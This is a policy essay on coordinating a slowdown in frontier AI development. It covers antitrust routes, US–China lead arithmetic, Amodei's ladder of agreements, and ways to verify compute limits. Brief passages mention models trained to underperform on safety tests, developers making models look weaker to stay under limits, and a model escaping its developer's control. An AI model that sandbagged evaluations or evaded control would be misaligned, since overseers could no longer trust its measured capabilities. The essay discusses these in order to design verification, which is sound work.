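The Trump administration was hostile to calls for an AI antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports Ferguson's view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they wanted barriers against new competitors, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies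 Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had in March called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking each other, a view that gives him little reason to help them slow down.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

Developers that want to hold back without an exemption still have some options, and the safest is for each to act alone.

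| Route | Protection from antitrust law | Is it decentralised? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company acts alone | Strong, because there is no agreement | Yes, but nobody else has to follow |
| Business review letter | Weak | Yes |
| Agreement convened by the government | Depends on the legal basis | Partly |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Strong, within its terms | Yes, unless it comes with a supervisor |

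OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay asked for nothing in return. A conditional pledge is riskier, because a plaintiff could call it an offer and a rival's matching pledge an acceptance. Companies could reduce that risk by addressing their conditions to the government, as Anthropic does when it proposes a law.

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. The department can answer that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable answer only states the department's current intentions, and it doesn't stop states or consumers from suing. Felstead suggests that AI companies hadn't asked for a letter by 2025 because a refusal to answer could leave them worse off. The department could plausibly approve joint testing, but it looks unlikely to approve a training limit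 after the administration's comments in September.

The White House Accord shows that the same administration will convene a voluntary agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The Accord carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't limit any company's output. If companies did agree on a limit, a president's signature would not be enough to protect them. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could help, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence and gives companies an antitrust defence for actions they take under those agreements. Such an agreement would still be non-coercive, but it would no longer be fully decentralised.

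Congress could pass an antitrust exemption modelled on a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one for sharing information or giving assistance on the risks of frontier models. A pause might need broader wording, and Felstead suggests allowing pauses only for defined safety reasons, with time limits and outside review. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, though stopping would then no longer be voluntary.

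A US exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts any agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The European Commission has also adopted general exemptions for some types of joint research, which Felstead suggests exploring for AI safety. These exemptions suit shared testing better than a joint limit on output. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce their risks, so developers don't need an agreement for that.

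### Are the companies serving themselves?

Critics accuse the leading developers of wanting rules that would keep rivals out. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting disclosure laws, new liability costs and limits on chip exports. Critics also accuse developers of offering voluntary promises to avoid stricter laws. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, dismissed the Accord on those grounds and called self-regulation by big tech "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

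Lobbying figures are weak evidence for either accusation, because a company that sincerely feared its technology would also lobby for safety rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

The content of the proposals is better evidence. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in its success. He argues that bank supervisors avoid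 this problem because they are backed by the government and the threat of large fines.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though it still supports holding safety talks under a different structure. That seems too strong for Anthropic, because the company delayed its own training without a waiver and Amodei has proposed a law that would let the government block Anthropic's models. The state laws in California and New York apply only to large developers, so they do little to keep start-ups out. The companies also made their proposals in public, whereas cartels usually hide theirs. Karpf himself believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition.

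A company's safety and commercial motives can both be real, because they often favour the same rule. Suppose a new law requires audits that cost $20 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue pays 0.2% of it, while a rival with $100 million pays 20%. The larger company's safety researchers may support the law because they fear a disaster, and its investors may support it because the audits burden the rival. The company may not know which argument persuaded it.

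Asking whom a rule would hurt is therefore more useful than guessing why a company supports it. A fixed audit fee protects large developers unless small ones are exempt. A cap on the size of training runs hurts the leader first, but it could also save every large developer billions in computing costs, so they would have a reason to want one even if AI posed no danger. Developers could answer the suspicion that they want a cap to save money by committing the savings to safety research and letting an outside auditor verify the spending.

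## Agreements between states and how compliance could be checked

An antitrust exemption or a new law could let US developers slow down together, but it wouldn't bind a developer in China. Without an agreement between states, a country can slow down only until a rival catches up. No authority stands above states, so any such agreement is decentralised.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and both normally advance at the same speed. If A stops completely, B catches up after six months. If A slows to half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so B catches up after a year. The table shows how long A can keep each pace before it loses its lead.

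| A's lead | A stops | A goes at half speed | A goes at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

A milder slowdown lasts longer but adds no more time for safety research. With a six-month lead, A can take 12 months to do six months' work at half speed, or 24 months to do 18 months' work at three-quarter speed. Either way, it gains six months for safety research, equal to the lead it gives up.

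One way to estimate the US lead is to measure how long before a new Chinese model's release a US model first beat its score. In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a commenter did this with an index of general capability kept by the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier. But Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese models are by some measures just as capable as advanced US ones.

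These comparisons cover models that the public can use, and companies may have stronger ones in-house. If a US company holds back a finished model, as Anthropic has done, the measured gap shrinks even though the company has lost no ability.

Abu Baker concludes that the leading US labs could slow down for about a month without an international deal, which is right if the lead is six months. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. To gain that much time, the United States would need China to slow down as well.

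Part of Amodei's answer is to make China slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the September essay asked the US government to keep powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Amodei also wanted action against smugglers and Chinese companies that use foreign data centres remotely. If a chip shortage held Chinese developers to half speed, US developers could also slow to half speed and keep their lead indefinitely. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, likewise treated access to chips as the main part of the gap that the United States can control.

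The rival may also slow down even without controls, because a follower learns from the leader. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. When the leader stops releasing better models, the follower has less to copy, so the table may be too pessimistic.

### The case for racing and the case against

The argument for racing starts from the belief that a rival would not stop. Connor Martin, in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. If so, restraint affects only who invents it first. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI, and that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. A state that holds back because of a promise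 it can't check might also find itself permanently at the mercy of a state that cheated. And a country in front can at least choose to give up some of its lead to work on safety, while a country in second place may feel it can't slow down.

This case depends on how China would behave if the United States verifiably held back. Nobody knows, because the United States hasn't tried it. China's past efforts to catch up aren't enough to tell, because in a stag hunt even a country that prefers mutual restraint races when it expects its rival to race.

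The usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is the belief that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is also a reason not to race. If the belief is right, a state that expected to lose would have a strong motive to attack or sabotage the leader first, as some runners-up did in the Intelligence Rising games. Both states would also be rushing to build a system they might not be able to control. Even if the winner kept control of its system, a few people could use it to dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one.

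Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would give a state complete domination over the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits expected from racing at much lower risk. The two papers make different assumptions about what the winner would gain, but their arguments complement each other, because a race for a decisive advantage is more likely to start a war, while a race for a smaller one leaves less to gain.

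Neither argument will persuade a government that thinks its own engineers can keep control and that its rival won't dare attack. Both beliefs are disputed, but evidence about the first is easier to get. A test that convinced both governments that current methods couldn't control a more capable model would do more for an agreement than another argument about payoffs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that US efforts to hold back Chinese companies themselves risk conflict and could wreck progress towards a global framework.

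### Slowing down at home first

The AI Futures Project takes a third position. Lifland writes that a domestic slowdown helps, but that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

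The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much safer another year or two of research would make superintelligent AI. Export controls might extend the US lead to a year or two, but are unlikely to extend it to many years. A deal with China is therefore probably necessary on the AI Futures Project's view, but only desirable on Amodei's.

A company could also pause first and see who follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier lab stop its capability research and move the staff to safety work and products. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams and resume training if nobody followed. At most, it would lose some of its lead. Irving points out that the alternative, a promise to pause if others do, commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. Governments would have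 the same trouble. If China responded to a US pause by praising cooperation and releasing another model, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether China had followed.

### China's response since September

China's first public response to Amodei was hostile, more to the export controls than to the slowdown. Castillo and Chan report that on 14 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its global governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* also dismissed the essay. Trump had told reporters the day before that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

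Chinese officials say they want some controls. Castillo and Chan note that Xi Jinping has called for a global governance framework, and that the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. Neither statement is an offer to slow down. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six weeks after Amodei's essay, and no Chinese developer was known to have announced a pause by early December.

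Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance at their meeting in late September. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the two sides to use that month's AI dialogue to define their most urgent safety concerns and to look at sharing research. After Xi's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either builds.

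A slowdown that kept the current ranking would suit the United States much better than China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), written with Simon Goldstein, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This matches the game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. China's objection is also a problem for Amodei, who wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its restrictions on chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills on export controls. The United States could instead offer to relax some controls as China proved that it was complying, but the extra chips would help China race if the agreement later collapsed.

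### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei's September essay sets out a series of possible global agreements, each more ambitious than the last. 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, describes four levels.

The least ambitious agreement would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. No government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so each has a reason to make its companies block requests for help. Outsiders can test whether public models refuse these requests. A state's own secret weapons programme would be much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

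At the second level, developers would all run the same tests for risks such as cyberattacks before releasing a frontier model. Other countries could repeat the tests after release, using their own computers if the model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. But a company could keep its most dangerous model in-house and never submit it, or train a model to do badly on the tests.

The third level is a worldwide limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considers at the edge of what is achievable. Inspectors would have to check what happens inside the company. If the rule were a 60-day wait before a new model could help build the next one, an inspector would have to know the day the model became usable and what every copy of it did during those 60 days. A small team could use the model for research while thousands of other copies did permitted work.

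The highest level is a drastic slowdown by all frontier developers, perhaps with a pause in training. 新智元 reports that Amodei has little hope of this in the near term because it would be hard to verify. More recently, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reported that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but that he questioned whether it could last.

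A complete halt isn't obviously harder to observe than a limit on the pace of development, because inspectors could look for any large training run without having to judge whether it was too fast. But a country that cheats on a halt is the only one still making progress, so it gains more from each month it goes undetected. Inspectors would therefore have to detect violations sooner and miss fewer of them.

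Some people want to slow AI because of the direction it is taking, which no level of the ladder covers. josefely (2026) wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* partly for friends who worry about lost jobs, and it cites an October poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. But an inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can't tell whether they are running a tutor or a replacement for a call centre, and a government competing for exports would be reluctant to let a foreign inspector find out.

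### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that verification would let the United States and China pace AI development without trusting each other. The usual precedent is nuclear arms control. Computing power is the natural place to start because frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

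Each country would first declare its large data centres and how many AI chips each contains. The number of chips limits how much training a country could do in a given time. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what outsiders think GPT-4 took in 2022. Other countries could check the declarations against chip sales, satellite pictures and electricity use. Those 10,000 chips would draw around 14 megawatts with cooling, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. A site that size might go unnoticed in an industrial city, but one large enough for a frontier model in 2026 would be much harder to hide.

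A country could more easily cheat inside a data centre it had declared. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this. The chips would save snapshots of a model at intervals during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and code it used. An inspector would choose two neighbouring snapshots at random and rerun the computation between them. If the result matched, that part of the record would be genuine. The inspector would then add up all the recorded work and compare it with what the chips could have done. If the records covered 70% of the capacity, the developer would have to explain the other 30%.

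Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every site. Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres and secretly misuses four of them. If inspectors visit 30 at random each month and always recognise a violation, they have a 48% chance of finding at least one in the first month and an 86% chance within three months. Whether three months is soon enough depends on how far ahead the country could get in that time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could tolerate a longer delay in detection when they thought the danger was greater, and the same reasoning should apply to states.

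Inspections create their own risks, since an inspector who can read training records might steal the methods in them. On-site evaluators would learn even more, including what the computing power is used for, which counting chips can't show. US companies have started to let evaluators in, but they come from organisations the companies chose, so China would have little reason to trust their reports about OpenAI. Each country might insist on placing its own evaluators in the other's labs, and the other's security services would strongly object.

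Verification tools take time to build, so a government that waits until it wants a slowdown won't be able to check one. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. These preparations commit nobody to slow down, which should make them easier to agree on. They would also give each side some practice at dealing with the other before much is at stake.

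### What to measure

Even with perfect inspections, inspectors need a number to compare with a limit. OpenAI's November proposal would use perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss. To calculate the loss, a tester takes the probability p that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and averages −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A model with a loss of 2.3 has a perplexity of about 10.

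This measure is attractive because the loss usually falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a government could set a limit before anyone reached it. But countries would have to agree on how to calculate it, because models split text into pieces of different sizes. If two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,500, a perplexity of 10 for the first is equivalent to about 4.6 for the second. Testers could solve this by averaging over characters instead. They would also have to keep the test passages secret, change them often, and watch for developers that made a model look worse than it was to stay within the limit.

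A larger problem is that pretraining is only one route to a better model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a pretrained model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. An inspector who measured only pretraining loss could have missed this improvement, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems rather than for predicting text.

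Developers would respond to a cap on pretraining by shifting computing power to reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses 70 units of computing power for pretraining and 30 for reinforcement learning. If an agreement limits pretraining to 35 units, the company can move the other 35 to reinforcement learning, more than doubling it, without buying or hiding any chips. Progress would probably slow somewhat, because the company presumably preferred the original split, but by much less than one might expect from halving pretraining.

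A limit on all training would close this gap, but reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does for customers, and the developer then uses the best answers to improve the model. Inspectors would have to trace what happened to the answers. A limit on total computing power would avoid this problem but would also restrict hospitals and banks that only wanted to use existing models.

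The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland contrasts this with the approach Amodei favours, which is to block models that pass a capability threshold before safety has kept up. A research cap covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and small experiments, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, but players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game cooperated badly when they didn't know where the danger began. Computing power is therefore probably the better basis for an agreement between rivals, as long as they lower the cap when research methods become more efficient. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a fixed cap would allow four times as much effective research after two years.

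### Agreements that rely on enforcement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a much stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk, and people could keep using current, safe AI in the meantime. Verification is central to the design because the parties don't trust each other.

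The ban on research is meant to prevent the discovery of more efficient training methods, each of which would weaken a limit on training. It is also the hardest part to check, because a researcher can work out a better method with a whiteboard and a few computers, while a training run needs a building full of chips.

The two leading countries could join such an agreement freely and accept penalties in advance, which would make it non-coercive between them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for roughly this kind of pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't depend on trust. For example, the parties might agree that if any country's model escaped its developer's control, all of them would stop training until inspectors found out why. Agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency is easier than arguing about it later,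 when one side may be ahead.

But a halt meant to prevent superintelligence everywhere can't leave other countries free to build it. If the coalition cut off a third country's chips, or threatened it with sanctions or force, it would be punishing that country for breaking rules it had never accepted. Salib would apply pressure even earlier, by having the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual deal. The threat might work, and the resulting deal could still make both countries safer. But it wouldn't be voluntary, and China would have a reason to leave once the United States could no longer carry out the threat.
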